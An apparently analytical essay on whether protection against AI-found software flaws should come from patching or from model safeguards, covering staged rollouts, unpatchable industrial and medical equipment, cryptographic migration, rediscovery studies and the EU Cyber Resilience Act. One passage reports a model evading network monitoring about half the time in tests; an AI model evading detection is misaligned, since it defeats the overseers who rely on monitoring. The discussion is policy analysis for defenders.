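### Staged rollout and rollback

The usual protection against a faulty patch is to install it on a few machines first. Say a company has 10,000 machines and patches 100 of them on day 0, another 900 on day 2 and the rest on day 4. If the patch stops machines from working and the company notices within two days, it loses 100 machines instead of 10,000. In exchange, 900 machines get the patch two days later and 9,000 get it four days later, a total of 37,800 machine-days of extra exposure.

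Let c be the chance that the patch breaks the machines, B the cost of one broken machine, a the daily chance of an attack on an unpatched machine, and A the cost of one break-in. The staged rollout is worth the wait if

9,900 × c × B > 37,800 × a × A.

If c is 1% and a break-in costs 100 times as much as a broken machine, the company should stage the patch as long as the daily chance of attack on each machine is below about one in 38,000. For most flaws, the chance is probably well below that. Once attackers are scanning the whole internet for a flaw, the chance may be far higher, and the company would do better to patch every exposed machine at once and accept some breakage.

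The most expensive failure of recent years happened partly because the security company CrowdStrike was not releasing its detection rules in stages. In July 2024 it sent a faulty update of these rules to all its customers' Windows machines at once, and by Microsoft's estimate 8.5 million crashed. Many could not start properly, so they could not download the correction, and staff had to repair them by hand.

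Staging catches only failures that appear quickly. Microsoft's defect would have passed any trial shorter than three months. By then, the company's ordinary rollback tools, which return a system to its previous version, could not quickly undo the change, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the old behaviour. Rolling back a security patch also brings back the flaw it fixed, after attackers have had a chance to study the patch.

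*Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security will ask companies to share more information about big patches before they take effect. This would be a modest improvement, because a bank with a few days' notice could schedule staff and reserve time for testing. The notice would only need to name the product and the date, which would give attackers very little information.

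Even so, an outage is usually better than a break-in. Microsoft restored its service in a day, but stolen medical records cannot be made private again. Steinhauer compares patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is inconvenient but better than letting it collapse. The comparison is weaker for places like hospitals and power stations, where an outage can hurt people and patches are hardest to install.

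### Equipment with slow fixes or none

An industrial controller is a small computer that runs machinery such as pumps and valves. A water company may be able to stop one only during planned maintenance, perhaps once a year, and it often wants the manufacturer to approve a patch before installing it. If a patch comes out a week after the maintenance, the patch latency is about 51 weeks, even though nobody was careless.

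In 2022 Microsoft reported in its *Cyber Signals* series that 75% of the most common industrial controllers on its customers' networks had severe, unpatched vulnerabilities. Those customers had bought a product for monitoring such networks, so they were probably more careful than average.

Medical devices are also slow to patch, because hospitals generally depend on the manufacturer to test and approve any change. In September 2022 the FBI told industry that medical hardware often stays in use for 10 to 30 years, and cited a security company's finding that 53% of connected devices in hospitals had known critical vulnerabilities. Since March 2023 US law has required manufacturers to include a plan for security updates when they seek approval for a new connected device. This will help as older devices are replaced, but a scanner bought in 2015 may still be in use in 2035.

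Both sets of figures are four years old and predate models that can search this kind of software for flaws with little effort. The number of known flaws in the same equipment has presumably grown since then, while the pace of patching has stayed about the same.

Other equipment will never get another patch because its manufacturer has ended support. Microsoft stopped providing free updates for most editions of Windows 10 in October 2025, and makers of home routers often stop after a few years. The release date F in the exposure window formula never arrives for these devices, so the window stays open until the owner removes them. Replacement is slow even for a government. In February 2026 CISA ordered civilian agencies to remove unsupported devices from the edges of their networks and gave them 12 to 18 months for most of the work.

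Abandoned software is harder to deal with because its users may not know they have it. For example, a volunteer may stop maintaining a small library while a dozen companies keep shipping it inside their products. If the code is open, anyone can write a fix, and AI makes this much easier. But there may be nobody left with permission to release the fix under the original name, so each company has to learn about the fix and add it to its own products. If the code belonged to a company that has closed, outsiders may have neither the source code nor the right to change it.

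The risk from all of this equipment is growing faster because of AI. Clayton told Congress that old systems were ageing much faster as computers became more capable, and Geller (2026), in *'What the hell is going on?'*, expects businesses to struggle to upgrade systems that weren't designed for today's threats. The FAA's outage, which began while a contractor was installing new equipment on an old network, suggests that upgrades carry their own risk.

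Model safeguards don't help much with this equipment in the long run. If they keep a capable model from attackers for 200 days, roughly the time open-weight models take to catch up, they protect a pump controller with 20 years of service left for less than 3% of those years.

### What can stand in for a patch

An operator who can't remove a flaw can still make it harder to reach. The simplest measure is to take the device off the public internet. If a water company's controller is reachable only from the company's own network, people scanning the internet can't find it, which stops most casual attackers. Someone who has already broken into an office computer on that network can still attack it.

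Isolation goes further by separating the device from the office network as well, with a firewall that allows only the few connections it needs. The best evidence for isolation comes from WannaCry, a worm that spread through Windows computers in May 2017 and disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 health trusts. Britain's National Audit Office found in *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017) that the infected organisations had unpatched or unsupported Windows systems. But it reported that managing their internet-facing firewalls better would have protected them whether or not they had patched.

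Complete isolation is rare, because a scanner has to send its images somewhere and an engineer has to connect a laptop to service it. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, is thought to have entered an isolated plant on a USB drive. Isolation also tends to weaken over time as people add connections for convenience and forget about them.

Stronger login checks protect against attackers who guess or steal passwords. In November 2023, attackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. US agencies concluded they probably reached it over the internet and used the manufacturer's default password. Stopping them would not have required a patch. But login checks don't stop attackers from exploiting a flaw like Log4Shell, which needs no password, and some old controllers have no login at all. For those controllers, the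 operator can put a separate gateway in front of the device and require a login there.

Monitoring gives the operator a chance to respond before an attacker does serious damage, though it doesn't block the attack. It may hold up better than the other measures against AI-run attacks, since even GPT-6 Astra evaded detection only about half the time in Irregular's tests. Many old devices keep no useful records, so the operator has to watch the network traffic around them. Someone also has to respond to the alarm, which is difficult for a small utility with no staff on duty at night.

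These measures work best together. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past the isolation, a 20% chance of getting past the login and a 50% chance of avoiding detection, the chance of managing all three is

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01,

or 1%, if the three are independent. They often aren't. An attacker who steals a maintenance engineer's laptop may inherit its network connection and its saved password, and the traffic will look normal. The flaw also remains, so the operator has to keep every measure working for as long as the device is in use.

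### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography makes data unreadable without a secret key and lets a computer check who sent a message. A mistake in one program that uses cryptography is an ordinary vulnerability that its maintainer can patch. A weakness in the underlying mathematical method is much worse, because it affects every program that uses the method, and all of them have to move to a different one.

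According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), The New York Times reported in early December 2026 that the NSA had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, announced no pause. In it, the companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

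This kind of migration is slow partly because both ends of a connection have to support the new method. A bank can't switch off the old one until its customers' devices and its payment partners have changed too. Some devices also have the old method built into their hardware. Updating can't protect data that an attacker has already copied, because the copy keeps its old protection and becomes readable once the attack works. Patching itself depends on cryptography, since devices check a digital signature to confirm that an update is genuine. If the signature method fails, an attacker could forge updates.

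The best-documented example is the move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist future quantum computers. NIST asked for proposals in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024. Britain's NCSC set out the rest of the work in *Timelines for migration to post-quantum cryptography* (2025):

| Target date | What organisations should have done |
|---|---|
| 2028 | Found everything that needs to change and made a plan |
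| 2031 | Moved their most important systems |
| 2035 | Moved everything |

The move to post-quantum cryptography spans 19 years, from the first call for proposals to the last target date. Parts of the work can go much faster. Google turned on a post-quantum method in Chrome in 2024 through an ordinary update. The late dates are mostly for long-lived equipment, which is also hard to patch.

Michele Mosca, a Canadian cryptographer, proposed a simple test of whether a migration is early enough. If data must stay secret for x years, the migration takes y years and a working attack is z years away, the data is safe only if

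x + y ≤ z.

If a hospital will take nine years to move to new encryption, and its medical records must stay private for 20 years, those records are safe only if an attack on the old encryption is at least 29 years away. People can roughly estimate when quantum computers will make such an attack possible by following progress in the hardware. An attack that an AI model discovers might run on existing computers, in which case the time left could fall to almost nothing without warning.

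An attack like that is the best argument for the NSA's reported request. Coordinated disclosure gives a maintainer 30 or 90 days, which is too short for a repair that takes years, and a leak halfway through would endanger everyone who had not yet finished the repair. A small team is less likely to leak the finding. But the NSA also breaks foreign codes, so users in other countries have some reason to doubt that it would hurry to get every weakness fixed.

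Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, disagrees with slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues for careful disclosure but says nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A simple calculation supports her. If outsiders have even a 1% chance each month of finding the same weakness, the chance that it stays secret throughout a nine-year migration is 0.99¹⁰⁸, or about 34%. At 5% a month, it is less than 0.5%.

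Continued research can also keep people from moving to an insecure encryption method. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for the post-quantum standards, in about an hour on a single processor core. Because they published the attack before NIST had standardised SIKE, the world did not have to migrate away from it. A pause in research would make people who report such flaws less likely to find them, but would not stop anyone else from looking.

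Restricting access to the details is easier to justify than pausing the work. The companies can withhold a working attack while telling standards bodies which methods to avoid, so that the migration can begin. But even that warning will draw attackers to those methods. The safeguards on the two companies' models also won't stop people who use other models.

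## When patching should carry the burden and when blocking should

The disagreement over patching and blocking is mostly about how long anyone can keep capable models from attackers. If that can be done for years, AI developers can protect software that nobody has fixed yet. If it can be done only for months, most of the protection has to come from the people who write and run the software, and AI developers can only give them a little time.

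### Three positions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want defences beyond aligning models and limiting their spread, and write that resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central". For hacking, that would mean software and organisations that can withstand an attacker with a good model. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor add that a model often lacks the context that makes a request harmful, so the main defences against misuse belong downstream of it. One of their examples is phishing, which email filters and browser warnings do more to stop than limits on writing emails could.

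The difficulty is that they also expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. Patching is largely organisational work, so it is subject to the same delays. In *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, Ellis (2026) notes that an attacker using a model does not need approval from a change advisory board, the committee that approves changes to a company's systems. He also describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because its software depends on something older than the iPhone. Resilience may be the right goal, but it will not protect systems like that one soon.

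Anthropic and OpenAI want to protect organisations in the meantime by putting safeguards on public models and giving defenders freer access. The best argument for this arrangement is that it gives slow organisations some time while letting everyone else use the rest of what a model can do. The two companies differ over who should get the freer access. Anthropic began with partners it had chosen. A week later, OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants to replace manual decisions with automated checks of identity and behaviour as far as possible, and says its safeguards will "rise with capability".

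This arrangement relies on each company to judge whether its own safeguards are good enough, and in spring 2026 their judgements were hard to reconcile. In April OpenAI considered its safeguards sufficient to release its current models broadly, and expected versions of them to be sufficient for more powerful models. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of models like Mythos. By then GPT-5.5, which had matched Mythos in AISI's attack tests, had been public for about a month. The companies may have meant different things by "enough", but outsiders had no common standard for deciding which was right. Tests by bodies such as CAISI partly address this problem.

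Anthropic's statement in May also makes a clear case for restricting release altogether, which was its policy for Mythos-class models at the time. Anthropic argued that such models make flaws much easier to find and exploit, while patches still take a long time to reach users. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, predicts that defenders will benefit more in the end but says there may first be "a few years of constant hacks". If the most dangerous period is temporary, that may be a reason to withhold the models until it is over.

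But a restriction that lasts until defences catch up may never end. The backlog of unpatched flaws in Anthropic's own program tripled between May and November, and some equipment will never get a patch. Rivals also keep releasing models. Anthropic was waiting for better safeguards rather than patches, and it released Fable 5 to the public 18 days after the statement. A developer that wants to wait for defenders needs a date or a measurable target, such as the share of serious flaws in their software that its partners have fixed.

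### Five conditions

Each position is right about some flaws and wrong about others. Patching should carry more of the burden the more of these conditions hold:

- Attackers already have other tools for the task.
- Other people would soon find the flaw anyway.
- The maintainer can write a fix, and operators can install it, before attackers do much harm.
- The task helps defenders more than it helps attackers.
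- Someone is both able and obliged to fix the flaw.

How well blocking works depends on what other tools attackers have, while how well patching works depends on whether someone will supply a fix and how quickly. Both can be weak at once, as with an old pump controller that has a well-known flaw. Any attacker can look up the flaw, and nobody will repair it.

Speed also depends on how easily someone can confirm that a flaw is real. Schneier and Raghavan classify systems by whether they are easy to verify as well as whether they can be patched. The owner of a large cloud platform can patch it within hours, but the platform may run thousands of services in parallel, so engineers may need much longer to tell a real flaw from a false alarm.

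Whether a task favours defenders depends partly on who lacks skills. Linder and colleagues count an answer's technical complexity towards its danger, but they also allow it to count as a benefit, because a small company's IT staff may lack expertise just as an attacker may. Complexity alone is therefore not enough reason to block an answer. The decision should also depend on which group has fewer alternatives, which is usually the small company.

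The last condition contains two requirements, and often only one is met. A large supplier may be able to fix a flaw but choose not to, and a publication deadline or a law can then help. A volunteer may have neither the time nor any duty to fix it, and a deadline then makes the flaw public without getting it fixed.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Researchers have studied rediscovery more than the other conditions. If it is rare, a model that refuses to look for an obscure flaw may keep attackers from finding it for years, but if it is common, refusing adds little protection and every day without a patch is dangerous.

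The sceptical case is Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, which he presented in 2004 and published in 2005. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. If the researcher discloses it, attackers learn of it and attack people who have not yet installed the patch, at a cost of U. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is no cost unless an attacker finds the same flaw, which happens with probability p. Users then suffer secret attacks, at a cost of K, and later the public attacks as well. Disclosure reduces the expected cost of attacks only if

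p(K + U) > U.

To estimate p, Rescorla examined how old programs were when people found the flaws listed in a public database. If researchers were using up a program's supply of flaws, they should find fewer as the program aged. He found only weak signs of this. His data were consistent with a supply so large that p was close to zero, and even under the most favourable estimate, finding half the flaws would take about two and a half years.

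Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order. When a critic on a mailing list disputed this from experience, Rescorla (2004) replied that rediscovery was "certainly an open question". Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), tried to settle it by counting Microsoft security bulletins that credited more than one finder. He then checked public reports and wrote to the finders to confirm that they had worked independently. He found independent rediscovery for 14 of the 182 credited flaws, or 7.7%. This figure is probably too low, because it covers only the period before each patch and Microsoft may not have credited every finder.

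Two larger studies followed in 2017. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND, examined more than 200 zero-days. Defense Daily reported that the average time from private discovery to public disclosure was 6.9 years. According to Sophos, a quarter of the flaws stayed undisclosed for less than about 18 months and a quarter for more than nine and a half years. The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* put RAND's rediscovery rate at around 6% within one year.

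Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, studied more than 2,600 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone operating system Android and the cryptography library OpenSSL. They counted a rediscovery when two parties reported the same flaw. The rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

| Flaws studied | What counted as rediscovery | Result |
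|---|---|---|
| Flaws in a public database, mostly 1997–2002 | Nothing directly; inferred from the pace of discovery | Near zero, or half found in about 2.5 years |
| 182 Microsoft flaws with a credited finder, 2002–2004 | A second independent finder before the patch | 7.7% |
| More than 200 zero-days | Discovery by someone else within a year | About 6% |
| More than 2,600 flaws in four products | Reports from two different parties | 12.7% |

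The results differ mainly because the studies looked at different flaws. RAND's flaws were valuable to exploit developers, who had reason to keep them secret and to prefer ones others would miss. Some were still unknown to the public when RAND studied them, according to a RAND press release quoted by Flashpoint. The browser flaws came from reports to software makers, and many people search popular browsers for the same rewards. That data could not include flaws that nobody reported.

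The timing differs even more than the totals. For Chrome and Android, over 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. At least 6.5% of the Chrome flaws therefore had a second finder within a month, compared with about 0.5% if a rate of 6% a year were spread evenly. Rediscoveries seem to come in bursts, perhaps because a new tool or technique leads several people to the same flaw. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about three years before two teams found it within days of each other.

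Herr and colleagues lowered the Harvard study's rates for Chrome and Firefox in October 2017, three months after the first version, partly because many of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's automated testing system reporting the same flaw repeatedly. They were right to discard those duplicates, since repeated reports from one tool are not independent discoveries. But thousands of people can now run the same AI model on the same code. Their repeated findings also come from one tool, yet each of those people could report the flaw or exploit it.

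Nobody has published a comparable rate for AI tools, although Anthropic has seen rediscovery become more common. Ozment had already named the use of similar tools as a likely cause of rediscovery. So it seems reasonable to expect a burst of rediscoveries after each major model release, and to assume that others will find any flaw a public model finds easily within weeks. The older rates may still be a fair guide to flaws that only a few specialists can find, even with a model's help.

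A low rate does not settle how useful patching is, either. In a joint presentation of the two 2017 studies, Ablon, Herr and colleagues pointed out that a low rate has two possible explanations. Flaws may be so numerous that two people seldom find the same one, in which case fixing one gives only modest protection, or they may be hard to find.

AI changes both sides of Rescorla's inequality. If p is 12.7%, disclosure is worthwhile only if the secret attacks would cost about seven times as much as the public ones. If p is 50%, they need only cost more than the public ones. Rescorla also gave some weight to delay, since most people would rather suffer an attack in several years than today, but delay is worth very little if someone else will find the flaw next month. However, models also build exploits from patches faster. Rescorla noted that quick development of attack software would raise U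 and that automatic patching would lower it. More rediscovery is therefore a stronger argument for reporting flaws in a browser that updates itself than in a hospital server that does not.

### How much delay a block can justify

An illustration shows how the share of attackers with other tools affects the case for blocking. Let s be the share of attackers who depend on the guarded model, r the share of their attempts that the block stops, and d the proportional rise in exposure because the block slows defenders. If harm is proportional to the number of attempts and to the exposure, blocking multiplies the harm by

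(1 − sr)(1 + d).

Blocking reduces harm if this is below 1, which is the same as

d < sr / (1 − sr).

The table shows how far exposure can rise before a block does more harm than good. The values of s and r are invented.

| Attackers who depend on the model (s) | Block stops 90% of their attempts | Block stops 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 426% | 82% |
| 40% | 56% | 25% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 2% | 2% | 1% |

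Suppose flaws stay open for 30 days on average and blocked requests add three days to that, so d is 10%. If 40% of attackers depend on the model, a block that stops 90% of their attempts is clearly worth having. If only 10% do, the block achieves almost nothing overall, because the extra three days help all attackers, including those who have never used the model.

The calculation makes several assumptions, and changing them can reverse the result:

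- Every attacker does the same amount of harm. If the 40% who depend on the model are mostly beginners who cause 5% of the damage, then 5% is the right value for s, and the tolerable rise in exposure drops from 56% to less than 5%. If they include the most destructive groups, it goes up.
- A blocked attacker gives up. Anyone who would switch to an open-weight model doesn't depend on the guarded one and should not count towards s.
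- The block slows all defenders equally. In practice it may hardly affect most companies and badly delay a few that are responding to a break-in.
- The values of r and d are independent. A developer that widens its safety margin will probably raise both.

There are no good public measurements of s or d. The refusal rates from the student competition don't estimate d, because they count refusals rather than the time defenders lose.

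The share s also falls over time. Suppose it is 40% when a new model appears and 10% some months later, after open-weight models have caught up. A block that stops 90% of dependent attempts and raises exposure by 20% would reduce harm by 23% at first and then increase it by 9%. A developer should therefore review each block regularly and relax it once other models can do the same task. Verified access can keep a block useful for longer. If verified access cuts the rise in exposure from 20% to 5%, the block still reduces harm by about 4% even when only one attacker in ten depends on the model.

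### Why finding and exploiting need different rules

The values for finding flaws are probably very different from those for building exploits. Ordinary scanners and open-weight models can already find many flaws, so few attackers depend on the best closed model to find them. Defenders constantly search their own code for flaws, so a block on finding them would slow a lot of useful work. If s is 10%, r is 90% and d is 15%, the block would increase harm by about 5%.

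Building exploits has usually been the scarcer skill. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), a RAND press release, says that the price of a zero-day exploit depends mostly on factors such as its inherent value and short supply, not on the labour of making it. A model that builds exploits on request could end that shortage. Many defenders can fix a flaw without an exploit, although some need one to prove the flaw is real. With s at 40%, r at 90% and d at 5%, blocking exploit building would reduce harm by about a third.

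These invented figures support the line Anthropic draws, with one qualification. Anthropic also blocks searches for flaws that other models can't find. That makes sense while s is high for those flaws, but maintainers are also the least likely to find them on their own. Verified defenders should be able to run those searches from the first day, because otherwise the block will leave the flaws unfixed as well as hidden.

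### Four cases

Suppose an online shop's search box lets a visitor read the customer database. This kind of flaw is common, and any scanner may detect it. Schneier and Raghavan put ordinary web applications on standard cloud software among the systems that owners can update quickly. The shop's programmer can fix the flaw in an afternoon, so patching should provide almost all the protection, and a model that refuses to look for the flaw mainly delays the repair. Blocking an exploit adds little protection, since public tools already exist, but it also hinders the programmer little. The exception is a shop that uses an abandoned add-on, which the owner may have to replace.

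Java4Shell is a harder case because the flaw was serious and new. Finding it with AI took about an hour, so blocking the search would probably have left Java vulnerable until an attacker did the same work. Oracle's patch protected people who ran Java directly, but not users of products that included their own copies of Java. Temporarily blocking AI from building exploits for those products could have helped their users in the first weeks, at least against attackers without a comparable model.

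Anthropic's rules are stricter for industrial controllers. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block even security assessments of this equipment, because attacks on it can cause physical damage. Linder and colleagues likewise use a harmful change to a hospital's backup power as their example of the highest level of risk. Blocking is easier to justify here than for ordinary software because few people have a legitimate need to test a controller. Most of them work for manufacturers, utilities or specialist firms, which a developer can verify.

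It is unclear how much attackers depend on the best models for this work. The Cloud Security Alliance describes Mythos Preview as weakest on old, custom-built and industrial systems, and notes that it stalled on AISI's simulated industrial network. It warns that the model might still succeed if the user has the expertise it lacks. However, Anthropic reported in a May update that Mythos Preview had solved both of AISI's simulated networks, so the weakness seems to have been brief.

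Neither blocking nor patching can provide most of the protection for a controller with 20 years of service left. Schneier and Raghavan recommend keeping such equipment behind a restrictive, constantly updated firewall. This shifts patching to a device the operator can patch, but someone still has to keep the firewall up to date for 20 years.

Some cryptographic weaknesses can be fixed without a slow migration. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that could forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity. An attacker could have used it to run a convincing copy of a bank's website. But the flaw was in one library, and the maintainers have patched it.

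A weakness in the mathematical method itself meets almost none of the conditions for relying on patches. Replacing the method can take a decade, and no single organisation is responsible for all the software that uses it. At first, protection therefore has to come mainly from blocking and secrecy. If RAND's rate of 6% a year applied, the chance that someone else would find the weakness during a nine-year migration would be about 43%. At that level of risk, withholding the details is worthwhile, but postponing the migration would be far too dangerous. The real chance could be higher, because RAND's data predates capable AI models.

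| | Common web flaw | Java4Shell | Industrial controller | Weak cryptographic method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers have other tools | Yes | Some do | Yes, for known flaws | Perhaps not |
| Others would soon find it | Yes | Probably | Probably | Unknown |
| Fix arrives in time | Usually | Yes for Java itself, later for other products | Often not | No |
| Task favours defenders | Finding does | Finding does | Only with verified users | Only among a few specialists |
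| Someone can and must fix it | Usually the site's owner | Oracle and other suppliers | The manufacturer, until support ends | No single organisation |
| Rule for finding flaws | Allow | Allow | Verified users only | Restrict the details |
| Rule for building exploits | Block, with little effect | Block while products await fixes | Block | Block |
| Main protection | Patching | Patching | Isolation | Secrecy, then migration |

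### Who pays for the repairs

When a developer lets more requests through because owners can patch the flaws, its customers get a more useful model and other people do much of the repair work. Rescorla described a similar problem with disclosure in 2004. Someone who finds a flaw can gain publicity or sell related services even if disclosing it leaves society worse off. He called this "a classic negative externality situation", meaning that the harm falls on people other than those who benefit. AI makes the problem worse because it has reduced the work of finding a flaw much more than the work of fixing one.

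Washington Spectator's *Patch work* (2026) notes that small teams with limited resources maintain much of the software under the internet. Patching also burdens operators. One person spending ten minutes assessing each of the 1,252 vulnerabilities in Microsoft's November update would need about 209 hours, or more than five working weeks, and many organisations would have to repeat at least part of that work.

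People should keep looking for flaws despite these costs, since a break-in costs more and attackers will look anyway. But whoever runs a large search should pay for more than the computing. A company that sends a volunteer 50 reports should also pay for someone to confirm them, write the patches and test them. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose to do some of this, but a maintainer cannot plan around help that a company may withdraw.

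The EU's Cyber Resilience Act legally requires companies that sell hardware or software in the EU to do part of this work. Under the act as adopted in 2024, reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72. It must send a final report within 14 days of having a fix or another remedy.

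The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and fix new ones without delay, normally for at least five years. They must provide free security updates and, where practical, turn on automatic installation by default. The most serious violations can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

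Volunteers who publish software without a commercial purpose are exempt from these duties. A manufacturer that builds their code into a product is responsible for the whole product. If it finds a flaw in the volunteers' code, it must tell them, and if it has written a fix, it must share that too. This division of work is sensible because it obliges companies that earn money from free software to help repair it. It may also send maintainers even more reports, some without a patch.

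The law still leaves gaps where blocking is weakest. The reporting deadlines start when there is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited a flaw, so a flaw that an AI has found but nobody has exploited does not trigger them. Java4Shell might not have triggered them at first, when nobody had confirmed a successful attack. Medical devices and cars are subject to separate rules. The act also does not require a hospital or a water company to install the updates it receives, although other EU rules require many essential services to manage their security risks. The duty to supply fixes generally does not cover products that reached the market before December 2027, a group that includes nearly all the industrial controllers now in service.
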